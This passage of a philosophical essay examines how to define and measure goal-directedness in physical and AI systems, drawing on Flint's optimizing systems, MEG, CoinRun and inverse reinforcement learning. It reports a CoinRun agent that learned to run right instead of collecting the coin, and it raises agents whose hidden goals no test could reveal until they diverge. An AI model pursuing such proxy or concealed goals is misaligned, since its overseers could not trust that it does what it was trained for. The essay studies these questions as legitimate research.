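An obvious repair is to take the smallest set that qualifies as the target. This set is unique because every target must include the states where the system ends up or to which it keeps returning, and the smallest contains only those. For the countdown it is {0}, which gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while a target of nine digits gives only 0.15. Under this rule, changing the stored 2 to a 3 clearly changes the target of the square-root program.

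The rule is less good at finding goals, because a smaller set has a longer description. We can describe the sealed chamber of Flint's builders by three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible states: whether the house matches the blueprint, whether the floor is muddy and whether the food has run down. From any starting state, the builders will finish the house, muddy the floor and eat the food. The smallest target is the single state in which all three facts hold, and it scores 3 bits. "The house matches the blueprint" covers four of the eight states and scores 1 bit. So the builders' actual goal is one of the larger sets that the repair discards, and their score includes 2 extra bits for the mud and missing food.

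The square-root program has side effects too. *The ground of optimization* gives its code, which stops when the slope is smaller than one hundred-millionth. In the final state, the guess is close to the square root of two, the stored slope is close to zero and the loop has ended, though nobody wrote the program to end a loop. In CoinRun's training levels, the smallest set does not help identify the goal, because all its states have the agent at the coin, the wall and the far right.

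Flint's shorter statement of his definition refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe", which would let us look only at the walls and ignore the floor. But someone has to choose the part, and in this example that amounts to choosing the goal.

### Pulling the outcomes apart

Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the candidate goals by moving the coin. Suppose a level is a row of 20 places. In training, the coin is always at place 20, so there are only 20 states, one for each place the agent can be, and "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end" describe the same state. If the coin can be anywhere, there are 400 states, and each phrase describes a set of 20, with one state in both sets. Reaching either set counts as log₂(400/20), or about 4.3, bits of optimization, so the bit count doesn't favour either goal. But when the coin is moved, the agent runs past it to the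 right-hand end, which fits only the second goal.

An intervention of this kind widens the basin. The system then ends in more states, so the smallest target grows, and we can rule out any candidate that doesn't cover the new end states. We can do the same to the builders' chamber by restocking the food every night and having a machine mop the floor. The house still gets built, so the smallest target is now the set of states with a finished house, whatever the floor and the food are like. The smallest target over a wide basin is much closer to the goal than the smallest target over a narrow one. Flint could adopt this method, since it uses only states, dynamics and outside changes.

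Langosco and colleagues had to separate more candidate goals, since an agent that passes the coin might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. They made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, even though the actor went on past it. On 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The paper concludes that the two components had learned different proxies for the reward. Looking inside the system would therefore not have revealed a single goal.

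Goals other than "moving right" still fit the behaviour. The agent might be getting as far as it can from its starting point, or holding down the control that moves it right. Starting it in the middle of a level or reversing the controls could distinguish these goals, but researchers can only test goals they have thought of. Langosco and colleagues accept that objectives they didn't consider might also explain the behaviour in their experiments.

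Tests can separate some rival descriptions of a goal but not others. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps the speed of sound there near 343 metres per second. If we fill the room with helium, in which sound travels about three times as fast, the thermostat will bring the temperature back to 20°C but will not bring the speed of sound back to 343 metres per second. No change of gas can separate temperature from the average kinetic energy of the gas molecules, because that energy depends on temperature alone. This is harmless, since the two descriptions always lead to the same predictions. The ambiguity is harmful when one agent collects coins and another collects coins only until the end of 2030, because they will eventually behave differently but no test before then can distinguish them.

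Interventions can also produce results that don't fit Flint's definition. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Flint's definition requires the system to reach its target from any starting point in the basin, and neither "the yellow thing" nor "the line" would qualify. To say that "the yellow thing" describes the agent's goal better, we need a measure that allows for exceptions.

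### The goal that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A candidate goal is represented by a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. MEG measures how well the assumption that the system is pursuing U predicts its decisions, compared with guessing at random.

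Entropy here measures how random a set of decisions is. For each level of success at U, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. Call these policies π*. The goal-directedness of the observed policy π toward U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over the policies π*. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information on which a decision depends, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average when the system behaves as it actually does. The first logarithm rewards the model for giving a high probability to what the system does, and the second subtracts the score of a pure guess.

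Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model that best predicts the mouse gives the correct side a probability of 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 in natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the most that a single choice between two options allows.

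MEG handles the padded targets well. Suppose a system chooses directly among ten outcomes and always picks 0. A utility function that is highest only at 0 predicts this perfectly and scores log 10, or 2.30. One that is equally high for nine of the ten outcomes, including 0, can at best give each of the nine a probability of 1/9, and scores log(10/9), or 0.11. These scores are in nats and match the 3.3 and 0.15 bits from the countdown.

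It does less well at finding the goal somebody had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, where wind sometimes blows the agent a square upward. They calculated the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares and scored each policy against the reward it was built to maximise. They also trained a neural network to find a utility function that gave a higher score.

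| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one square, the search missed the best utility function, which can happen because it guarantees only a lower bound. With four squares, it found one that scored nearly twice as high as the true reward. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of just those squares predicted it better. Choosing the best predictor would therefore give this agent a narrower goal than the one it was built for. Mistakes can also make another utility function score higher than the true reward. A policy that moved at random one time in ten scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. This is presumably because the π* models give lower probability to errors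 that lose more reward, while random moves are equally likely to be large or small errors.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision can affect a later outcome T only through some earlier variables S, the decision is at least as goal-directed toward S as toward T. If crouching at the hole affects whether the cat eats a mouse only by affecting whether it catches one, the cat scores at least as high for catching as for eating. They present this as an advantage, since an agent directed at next week's outcomes must be at least as directed at the outcomes tomorrow through which it affects them. But it also means that a rule that selects the goal with the highest score will never rank an end above its means. Scheffler showed that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the theorem is stronger because it identifies which rival goals must fit at least as well.

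The score also could not have shown, from the training levels alone, that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system has met, and that a goal can predict well merely because it is correlated with the true one. They suggest also looking at behaviour under interventions, which would include moving the coin.

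### Is the choice of goal objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that MEG and its relatives don't measure an objective property. Their main objection is about granularity. A goal can be described by a list of propositions, such as that the mouse gets this cheese and gets it now. They ask how we could tell a system directed at that goal from one directed at the same list with one more proposition added. For example, the mouse might want any cheese, cheese to eat today, or just an end to its hunger. A longer list describes a smaller set of states, so this is the same problem as the 511 targets, and it restates Scheffler's point.

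MEG partly answers the granularity objection. The extra proposition changes the score if and only if it affects what the system does. So the objection still applies, but only where nobody has separated the candidates or nobody can.

They use their other examples to criticise the formula. In one, a mouse chooses between left and right, but a black hole swallows it either way, so random movement is as good as any strategy for reaching the black hole. MEG gives a score of 0 to a goal that the system can't influence, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the score depends on how we set up the model, because left and right could lead to different states that happen to have the same value. They also point out that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal when no behaviour could score higher. That is true, but it only counts against reading 0 as "no goal". MacDermott and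 colleagues had already said that their measure captures the *evidence* a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

A different problem arises when two mice each decide by watching the other. MEG works on causal diagrams without loops, and here each decision depends on the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the methods for handling such loops quickly require too much computation, or assume too much about the mice. This limits where one can apply MEG, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals.

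Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. From this they infer that goals are not directly encoded in a network. The evidence is thin, because they tried only simple classifiers on raw weights, and networks with very different weights can compute the same thing.

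They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they warn that their results are "highly dependent" on which variables one chooses to measure. But one ascription can still be better than another. Once we fix the variables and include levels where the coin has been moved, "the right-hand end" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "the coin" does, whoever does the calculation.

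### Any behaviour maximises something

MEG also has to avoid a trivial result that Rohin Shah raised in the alignment literature. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually brings about and 0 to everything else. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises the utility function that values exactly those twitches, but it isn't aiming at anything, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal.

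Scheffler started with an animal that plainly has a goal and asked which goal it is, whereas Shah's argument, like the equilibrium problem, assigns goals to things that have none. *Defining optimization* describes a counterpart for physical systems, in which one takes whatever outcome a system reaches as its target. The wiki page doesn't treat this as a serious challenge, but it says a good definition should clear the matter up.

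Flint's definition largely does so, because the target set has to stay the same after every perturbation. The exact arrangement in which billiard balls come to rest is not a target, since a nudge changes it. A nudge is no problem for the trivial utility function, because we write it after the event and can then write another. Flint's requirement rules out fitting a target to each outcome in this way, but it doesn't rule out the 511.

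MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by excluding the system's own actions from the outcomes it might value. Without that restriction, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* develops a similar idea in reply to Shah. Under its definition, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility, where "best" can mean quickest or shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and calculates that twitching maximises the odd utility function. A chess program's moves are easier to predict by asking what would win the game than by working through the code by hand.

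Shah answered that this argument would also apply to laptops. Many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that laptops will take over the world. His objection works against "quickest", which depends on who is predicting. "Shortest" is less personal, but it depends on the programming language. The reply is that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. For something as simple as a twitching robot, though, that amount could exceed the difference in length between the two programs, so the verdict is reliable only for systems whose behaviour is complicated enough to make the translator's length negligible.

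### Behaviour without a reward

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value face a precise version of Scheffler's problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any behaviour the program observes.

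Langosco and colleagues relate their result to a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some rewards are indistinguishable because they are rescaled versions of each other and rank every policy the same way, like the temperature and the energy of the gas. Others explain the observed behaviour equally well but would call for different behaviour in some further situation. The coin and the right-hand end were rewards of this second type, so observing the agent in more situations can distinguish them. They are a good modern counterpart to Scheffler's mouse and cream.

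Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reached a stronger conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Ordinary reward inference assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that we know how it goes wrong. People make systematic mistakes, so we have to infer both what they want and how they act on it, but behaviour determines only the combination of the two. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in every situation we could ever arrange. It may want cheese and be good at getting it. It may hate cheese and always choose the option it likes least. Or it may want nothing and move toward cheese by reflex. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so we can't distinguish them by moving the cheese.

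MEG doesn't separate them either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that does as badly as possible on a utility function scores as high as one that does as well as possible, so "wants cheese" and "loathes cheese" both score 0.69. They suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance, but this assumes that systems try to get what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Turning a competent cheese-lover into a cheese-hater that chooses as badly as possible takes only two minus signs, one in the utility function and one in the choice rule, and the reflex account may well be the shortest of the three. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people want that can't come from observation.

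None of this counts against Flint's definition, which doesn't mention wants. Under it, all three accounts describe the same optimizing system, whose target is the mouse at the cheese. But someone who wanted to help the mouse would still have to choose between the accounts, because on one the mouse wants cheese and on another cheese is what it most wants to avoid.

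## A liver, a tree and some added variables: where the system ends and what describes it

The last of the four classic objections is that if an observer chooses where a system ends and which variables describe it, the observer may also be the source of its purpose. For example, anyone who scores how well a mouse pursues cheese has already decided that the system consists of the mouse and the cheese, and that the variables that matter are which side the cheese is on and which way the mouse turns.

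### The observer in the older accounts

Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no rule for separating an object from its surroundings. Where the boundary is drawn affects their verdicts, because on their account only an object that supplies its own energy can be purposeful. An electric heater with a thermostat takes its energy from the mains, so it is passive and can't be purposeful. If we count the power station and its coal as part of the object, the same heating becomes active. Rosenblueth and colleagues also conceded that each division in their classification "singles out arbitrarily one feature" that they found interesting, and that many other classifications were available.

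In a footnote to his 1950 criticism, Taylor pointed out another consequence. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a static object, such as a lamp post on a busy street, exhibits behaviour if the things around it move.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts a more damaging example from the same exchange. The 1943 paper excluded clocks because they reach no specific final condition, but a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January does reach one. Its hands then stand in a definite correlation with another event, the new year, so the clock has a purpose under a literal reading of the definition. Only an observer thinking about the new year can see an end in this.

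Ashby accepted the observer's role. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he noted that a real pendulum has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, chemical impurities and a population of bacteria as well as a length and a position. Any object therefore contains infinitely many possible systems, and by "system" he meant a list of variables that an investigator has picked out, not the object itself. Nagel also accepted some relativity. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* quotes a 1961 passage in which he called it at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. He suggested that the same system might often be "classified in alternative ways depending on the perspective from which it is viewed". He nevertheless went on to endorse the systems approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener.

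Both choices, of a boundary and of variables, remain in Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

### A liver that earns a salary

In his essay on the bottle cap, Filan also asked about his own liver. If it stopped working, he would earn less money. A definition that counts a thing as optimizing whatever would be lower without it therefore makes the liver an optimizer of his bank balance, which seems absurd. Filan later explained that he denied only that the liver optimizes income. He had no doubt it optimizes something, since it does its various jobs reliably.

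Flint considers a closed system that contains the person, the liver and the whole economy. It is an optimizing system because it tends toward configurations in which the person's bank balance is high, despite a reasonable variety of obstacles. Its basin of attraction contains only configurations in which the person is healthy and so has a working liver. But Flint holds that there is in general no answer to which part does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. He recommends asking only whether the overall system is an optimizing system.

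This deals with the heater, because a closed system includes its own supply of energy, so nobody has to decide whether the heater or the power station is the source. It also stops us from crediting the liver with the salary. But someone still has to decide which closed system to look at, and one liver belongs to several. One of them consists of the liver, the blood, the pancreas and some food, and it brings blood glucose back to about 5 millimoles per litre after a meal or a fast. Hormones from the pancreas control whether the liver stores sugar or releases it. Without the pancreas, the system loses this target, as in untreated diabetes. If we extend the region to include the employer and the bank, we get Flint's system, whose target is a high bank balance.

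Sommerhoff's directive correlation answers Filan's question the way he wanted. The liver stores sugar when blood glucose is high and releases it when glucose is low. Either response in the wrong circumstance would push the level further from normal, so the liver is directively correlated with the state of the blood. If the outcome is instead that Filan gets paid, and the circumstance is whether his employer wants a report by Monday or by Friday, the liver does the same thing in both cases, so there is no correlation with respect to income. Removing the liver would ruin both outcomes, but only normal glucose depends on the liver matching its response to the circumstance.

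To apply the condition, we have to separate the liver's response from everything else happening in the body. Flint wanted to avoid making such separations, with good reason, because many systems don't divide neatly. But people who ask which part is the optimizer often want to know which part to repair, inspect or switch off. Saying that the economy as a whole is an optimizing system is correct, but it doesn't help them choose a part.

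### A tree in a box

Flint's main example of a system that doesn't divide into an optimizer and something being optimized is a tree. He imagines a sealed box 100 metres on each side, with soil at the bottom, air above and one tree. The tree grows from a seed or sapling to its full size, even if someone strips leaves, saws off branches or cuts it down to a stump. He considers two candidates for the optimizer. The first, natural selection, shaped the tree but acted outside the box. The second is the tree's DNA, where small changes can disable the tree. But every cell has a copy, so changing one copy does little, and the DNA achieves nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree to gather energy and water.

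The argument about natural selection depends on how much we include in the system and how long we watch it. A system that includes a whole forest over a million years also includes natural selection. Its trees would come to suit its soil from many different starting populations, and would do so again after a fire. Flint can reasonably study a single tree over a single lifetime, but the conclusion that selection isn't the engine follows from that choice.

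He also has to decide what goes into the box. The tree dies if the seal keeps out sunlight, and even with glass walls it may run out of carbon. Ninety metres of ordinary air above the soil would contain about 190 kilograms of carbon, enough for less than 400 kilograms of dry wood, but a large oak contains several tonnes. Decaying matter in the soil would release more carbon, and Flint specifies an atmosphere "conducive to the tree's growth", so we can add enough carbon dioxide for the tree to reach full size. But we know how much to add only because we have already chosen a full-grown tree as the target, and someone interested in mushrooms would stock the box differently.

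Flint's time limit T matters in the same way. If T is a hundred years, a box containing an oak tends toward a large tree. If T is several thousand years, the tree has died and rotted, and any seedlings have had to live on what it left. None of these descriptions is false. Without the word "optimizer", we no longer have to choose which part of the system it refers to, but we still have to choose the region, the supply and the period.

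The claim that a tree has no separate engine is also less certain than it looks. Flint calls a system *dualistic* to the extent that we can distinguish the engine of optimization from the object being optimized. He notes that such systems tend to withstand changes to the object, while small changes to the engine disable them. One reader pointed out that this difference can't define dualistic systems, because a well-built AI's engine should survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data, and so be as robust as the object it works on.

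Another reader made an observation that works better. An agent is easier to retarget by interfering with what comes before its decisions than with what comes after them. If we make a thermostat's sensor read three degrees low, the room settles three degrees warmer. If we halve the heater's power, the room still settles at 20°C, provided the weather isn't too cold for the weakened heater. We can find this asymmetry by experiment and use it to locate the controller.

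Plants have something similar. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported that grass seedlings bend toward light from one side, although the bending happens well below the tip. Seedlings with an opaque cap over the tip did not bend, while seedlings covered lower down did. In young shoots, then, the tip seems to set the direction of bending and the stem below follows. Flint may be right that no part of a tree is the engine of its growth to full size, but whether a system has an engine may depend on which of its targets we ask about.

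### The pilot and the ship

Ashby had already taken Flint's position on boundaries. Nahas quotes him in 1953 saying that one of his machines should be understood as "the whole thing, organism and environment". The philosopher Hans Jonas, a critic of cybernetics, took the opposite view. He argued that when a pilot steers a ship, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and we aren't inclined to say that pilot and ship have merged into one purposive whole. But the cyberneticians would have to say so, because when automatic steering gear replaces the pilot, they place the purpose in the sensor, the rudder and the link between them, and they have no grounds for treating a ship with a pilot differently.

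Jonas added that a pilot who only follows orders is in the position of the steering gear, because the purpose of the voyage lies with the commander. Flint would answer by widening the region. The ship and its pilot tend toward a certain heading. With the commander included, the system tends toward a port, and with the shipowner included, it tends toward a profit. Each statement is true of a different region. For Jonas this is a regress that stops only at a being with ends of its own. He traced those ends to the fact that a living thing has to keep working to exist.

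If he is right, organisms have a boundary that no observer has to draw. The parts that keep one another going make up the system, and everything else is environment. The boundary surrounds the whole person rather than the liver, which soon decays outside a body, and it follows the tree's bark and roots rather than the walls of the box. But a candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air it needs. The criterion also excludes thermostats, guided missiles and the program that finds the square root of two, all of which would still exist if they stopped working toward their targets. That may be an advantage for someone who wants to say what is special about organisms, but a definition meant to include a computer running gradient descent can't use this criterion.

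### Variables that reset to zero

People who agree on the region can still describe it with different variables. In the gas example, two ways of counting a fixed set of states gave different numbers of bits. Here, people can also choose the set of states.

A reader of Flint's essay showed how much this matters by adding variables that do nothing. Take any system whose basin contains B states and whose target set contains A of them. Add k variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and let the dynamics set all of them to 0 at every step. Each old state in the basin now comes in 2ᵏ versions, while the system still ends in only A states, all with zeros in the new places. The optimization is therefore

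log₂(2ᵏB / A) = k + log₂(B / A),

which is k bits more than before. With a hundred added variables, the program that counts down from any digit to 0 scores 103.3 bits instead of 3.3.

Adding variables also changes whether something counts as an optimizing system. With one added variable, the basin of the capped bottle of water is twice the size of its target set, so the bottle scores 1 bit instead of 0. The bottle also passes the perturbation test for that variable, which returns to 0 if someone changes it to 1. The same addition makes a rock or a satellite count as an optimizing system.

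Flint has a partial answer because he insists on analysing the physical system. An added variable that corresponds to nothing in the bottle isn't a fact about its atoms. Nobody can change it from 0 to 1, so the claim that it returns to 0 is empty. If the variable does correspond to something, a physical process has to reset it, and that process must release heat. By a result of the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

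But real variables can have the same effect as the imaginary ones. The reader's more serious example was a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. A computer that clears a megabyte of memory takes it from any of 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ states to one, a reduction of about 8.4 million bits, compared with about 10 bits for finding the square root of two from a wide range of guesses. The clearing is real, and anyone can check that the memory goes back to zero after someone writes to it, but it is not very interesting.

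This doesn't require a computer either. If someone shakes the capped bottle, the water sloshes for a while and then lies still. If the description includes only whether each molecule is inside or outside, the bottle isn't an optimizing system. If it also includes whether the water is moving, the bottle is an optimizing system for still water, as the billiard table was for still balls. Most ordinary objects have many such variables, since sound dies away in them and temperature differences even out. Flint's conclusion that the bottle isn't an optimizing system depends on leaving these variables out.

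### The simplest description

The reader who added the variables wondered whether to require using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space, which would mean choosing the simplest adequate description. They suspected that the result would still depend on the observer's prior, meaning the starting assumptions about which descriptions count as simple. The two ways to apply the razor both support this suspicion.

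One way is to subtract a penalty for complexity from the score. This has little effect on the construction, because the instruction "set all the extra variables to 0" is equally short however many there are. Only their number, k, has to be written out, which takes about log₂ k bits. Adding a million variables therefore adds about 20 bits to the description and a million bits to the optimization.

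The other way is to choose the simplest description first and measure optimization afterwards. This removes variables that make no difference, since a description without them is shorter and predicts just as well. A real variable, such as the sloshing of the water, stays only if the description needs it for its predictions. The sloshing is needed to predict what the bottle sounds like, but not to predict only where the water is.

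The reader hoped that any two observers might at least agree to within a fixed amount, by analogy with the theorem from the twitching robot example that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. But that theorem limits the difference in the *lengths* of descriptions, not in what the descriptions imply. Suppose that in one observer's language, a room takes 200 bits to describe without a thousand self-clearing switches in its wall and 203 bits with them, while in another's the figures are reversed. The length of each description differs by only 3 bits between the languages. But each observer chooses the shorter description, so the first leaves out the switches and the second includes them, and their measures of optimization differ by a thousand bits.

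A better remedy is to separate systems that have no causal contact, as with the stray cells in the Game of Life. The countdown and the added variables don't affect each other, so we can split the dynamics into independent pieces and score each one. This gives 3.3 bits for the countdown and 1 for each variable, and the countdown no longer gets credit for the resetting. The split needs only the dynamics, so Flint could adopt it. It fails if someone builds a countdown that pauses for one step whenever a switch is on, because the pieces then interact. But that program does clear a hundred switches as part of its work, so 103.3 bits is a fair count. The problem of the cleared memory remains, because the number of bits is a poor guide to whether the result matters to anyone.

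### Finding the system by experiment

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to identify agents by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on icy ground to get some cheese. An experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is likely to be, and checks whether the mouse's choices change. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

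The added variables fail this test because they would keep resetting even if resetting had different consequences. The liver fails it with respect to income, since it would work the same way if a healthy liver made people poorer. The test rules out much of what the choice of variables had allowed.

The choice of boundary still matters, because where a system ends in time affects what we take its goal to be. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat keeps switching it on and making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They draw the same conclusion about neural networks, which generally won't adapt once training has finished, though the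 training process would have produced a different network. In CoinRun, the finished agent ran to the right-hand end whether or not the coin was there. If the reward had been at the left-hand end throughout training, the process would presumably have produced an agent that ran left. Only the larger system, which includes the training process, follows the reward.

The tree gives a similar result. Suppose someone moves a lamp so that the more a shoot bends toward the lamp, the less light it gets. An individual shoot would probably keep bending, but over many generations natural selection would favour shoots that didn't. On this test, the tree with its evolutionary history is a better candidate for an agent than the tree alone, although Flint's box left the history out.

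The test also requires a starting list of variables. If the model of the mouse includes the cheese, the experiments show that the mouse chooses its position to get cheese. If the model includes only the ice and the mouse's position, the same method leads to the conclusion that the mouse is trying to reach a certain square.

Another reader suggested a different approach to Flint, based on information theory. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues look for boundaries by splitting a system into a candidate part and its environment, then measuring how much information the part's present state shares with its next state, with or without allowing for the environment's contribution. An organism's present state shares a great deal of information with its next state, while that of a patch of air does not.

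The variables that reset to zero score zero on this measure, because their next state is 0 whatever their present state. Variables that never change raise the score. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and stays as it is, shares exactly 1 bit with its future, so a thousand such switches add a thousand bits. A rock therefore scores very highly as an individual. Without the allowance for the environment, the measure also can't locate a boundary. Adding parts never lowers the score, so the largest region always scores at least as high as any region inside it. The measure may help to identify which things persist as units, but it includes the rock, which Flint wanted to exclude.

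### Which relativity is harmless

The remaining option is to accept the observer's role, as David Abel and colleagues do in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. Earlier writers had treated it as essential that an agent have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on the frame.

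Frame-dependence alone doesn't show that goals are subjective, although some critics draw that conclusion from similar arguments. Velocity also depends on a frame. A train that passes a platform at 30 metres per second is at rest relative to its passengers, and it is moving backward relative to a car that overtakes it at 40. Its speed is still not a matter of opinion, because once we know how two observers are moving, we can convert one's figures into the other's. Some facts are also the same in every frame. If two trains are separating at 20 metres per second, no choice of frame brings both to rest. Taylor's static object is a harmless case of frame-dependence, because a lamp post does change its position relative to the traffic.

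In optimization, too, there is something all observers agree on, however they are moving: whether a system recovers from a disturbance. If the coasting space probe is set back a kilometre, it never makes up the distance. An observer travelling alongside an undisturbed probe can describe it as permanently at rest, as if it had reached a target, but the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed probes stays the same in every frame of reference. For a marble in a bowl, the gap between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one shrinks to nothing, again in every frame.

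Other changes of description can alter whether a system converges. Suppose an observer measures distance with a ruler that doubles in length every day. After ten days, a gap of one kilometre measures about a thousandth of what it did, and it keeps shrinking. By this standard the probe converges, and so does any system whose disturbances grow more slowly than the ruler. We can exclude such rulers on physical grounds, because no rod behaves like that and ordinary rods agree with one another. Frame-dependence is therefore harmless only if something limits which frames are allowed, independently of the verdict the observer hopes to reach.

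Ashby himself did much to limit the observer's choice of variables. He required the observer to keep changing the list until the variables' present values determine their next ones, and whether a list passes this test depends on how the object behaves. A pendulum's angle is not enough, because a pendulum at 5 degrees may be swinging left or right. Adding its velocity is enough, as long as nothing else is acting on the pendulum.

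Under Flint's definition, this means that an observer who leaves out variables can miss optimization but can't find any that isn't there, as long as the remaining list passes Ashby's test. Suppose one observer's list passes the test and shows a room settling at 20°C, while a second observer's longer list also includes the movement of the air. The first observer's target corresponds to all the states on the longer list with a temperature of 20°C, whatever the air is doing. The room still reaches this set from the corresponding basin, because the temperature develops in the same way whether or not anyone tracks the air. The longer list can reveal further targets, such as still air, but the first remains a target. If two observers have different lists that both pass, they can combine them, and both findings still hold.

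Flint's requirement that the configurations be physical is still needed to exclude imaginary variables, because a variable that always goes to 0 easily passes Ashby's test. With that requirement in place, two observers can give different answers about whether a bottle is an optimizing system without contradicting each other, because one has looked at where the water is and the other at whether it is moving. But longer lists of variables produce more targets, so nearly everything is an optimizing system for something, as Nagel feared. The useful statements specify the target, the region and the period, as in "this house returns to 20°C through an ordinary winter", and anyone can test them.

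The number of bits depends on which list of variables is used. The countdown scores 3.3 on one list and 103.3 on another, and both lists may describe real switches and pass Ashby's test. We can convert one figure into the other only if we know exactly which variables the second observer added. We can compare two programs by their bits if both are described with the same list. To say that a tree does more optimizing than a thermostat, we would first need a list that suits them both.

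## A marble in a balance organ: the same motion with and without a purpose

If two observers agree on a system's boundary, the variables that describe it and how long to watch it, they will also agree on which states it returns to after a disturbance. Bedau uses a pair of marbles to argue that they could still be unable to tell whether the system has a goal.

One marble rolls around in an ordinary bowl, and another rolls around in a bowl-shaped organ inside an imaginary animal that keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. Both marbles obey the same laws and return to the bottom after a disturbance, but only the marble in the animal has a function, which is to help the animal balance. The marble in the ordinary bowl also gains a function when a person stands the bowl on a surface and watches the marble to find out how stable the surface is. Shrimps have similar organs,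 small sacs containing grains of sand that press on sensory hairs when the animal tilts.

Bedau concludes that a system's own causal dynamics do not determine whether it is goal-directed. He thinks the plain marble lacks value, because its return to the bottom benefits no one. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the steam engine.

In a note, he qualifies this claim in two ways. Value is necessary for a goal but not sufficient. Rain benefits a wheat field, for example, but it doesn't fall in order to do so. The benefit also need not be real, as long as an appropriate person believed in it or intended it. A pump that gives a patient a useless medicine would still meet the condition if the doctor thought the medicine worked.

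### Benefits and interests

This differs from the proposal, which Bedau rejects, that a system has a goal when people take an interest in its end state. That proposal has trouble explaining goals before people existed, and Bedau points out that people don't care about most goals even now. There are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody.

On his account, the beneficiary can be the organism itself. Something is good for a plant if it promotes interests that the plant itself has and that don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

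The exception for mistaken beliefs fits badly with this. If someone believes that a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl prevents earthquakes, the marble seems to meet the condition although it benefits nobody. This doesn't refute the account, because value is only a necessary condition, but Bedau would need a further condition to exclude the marble.

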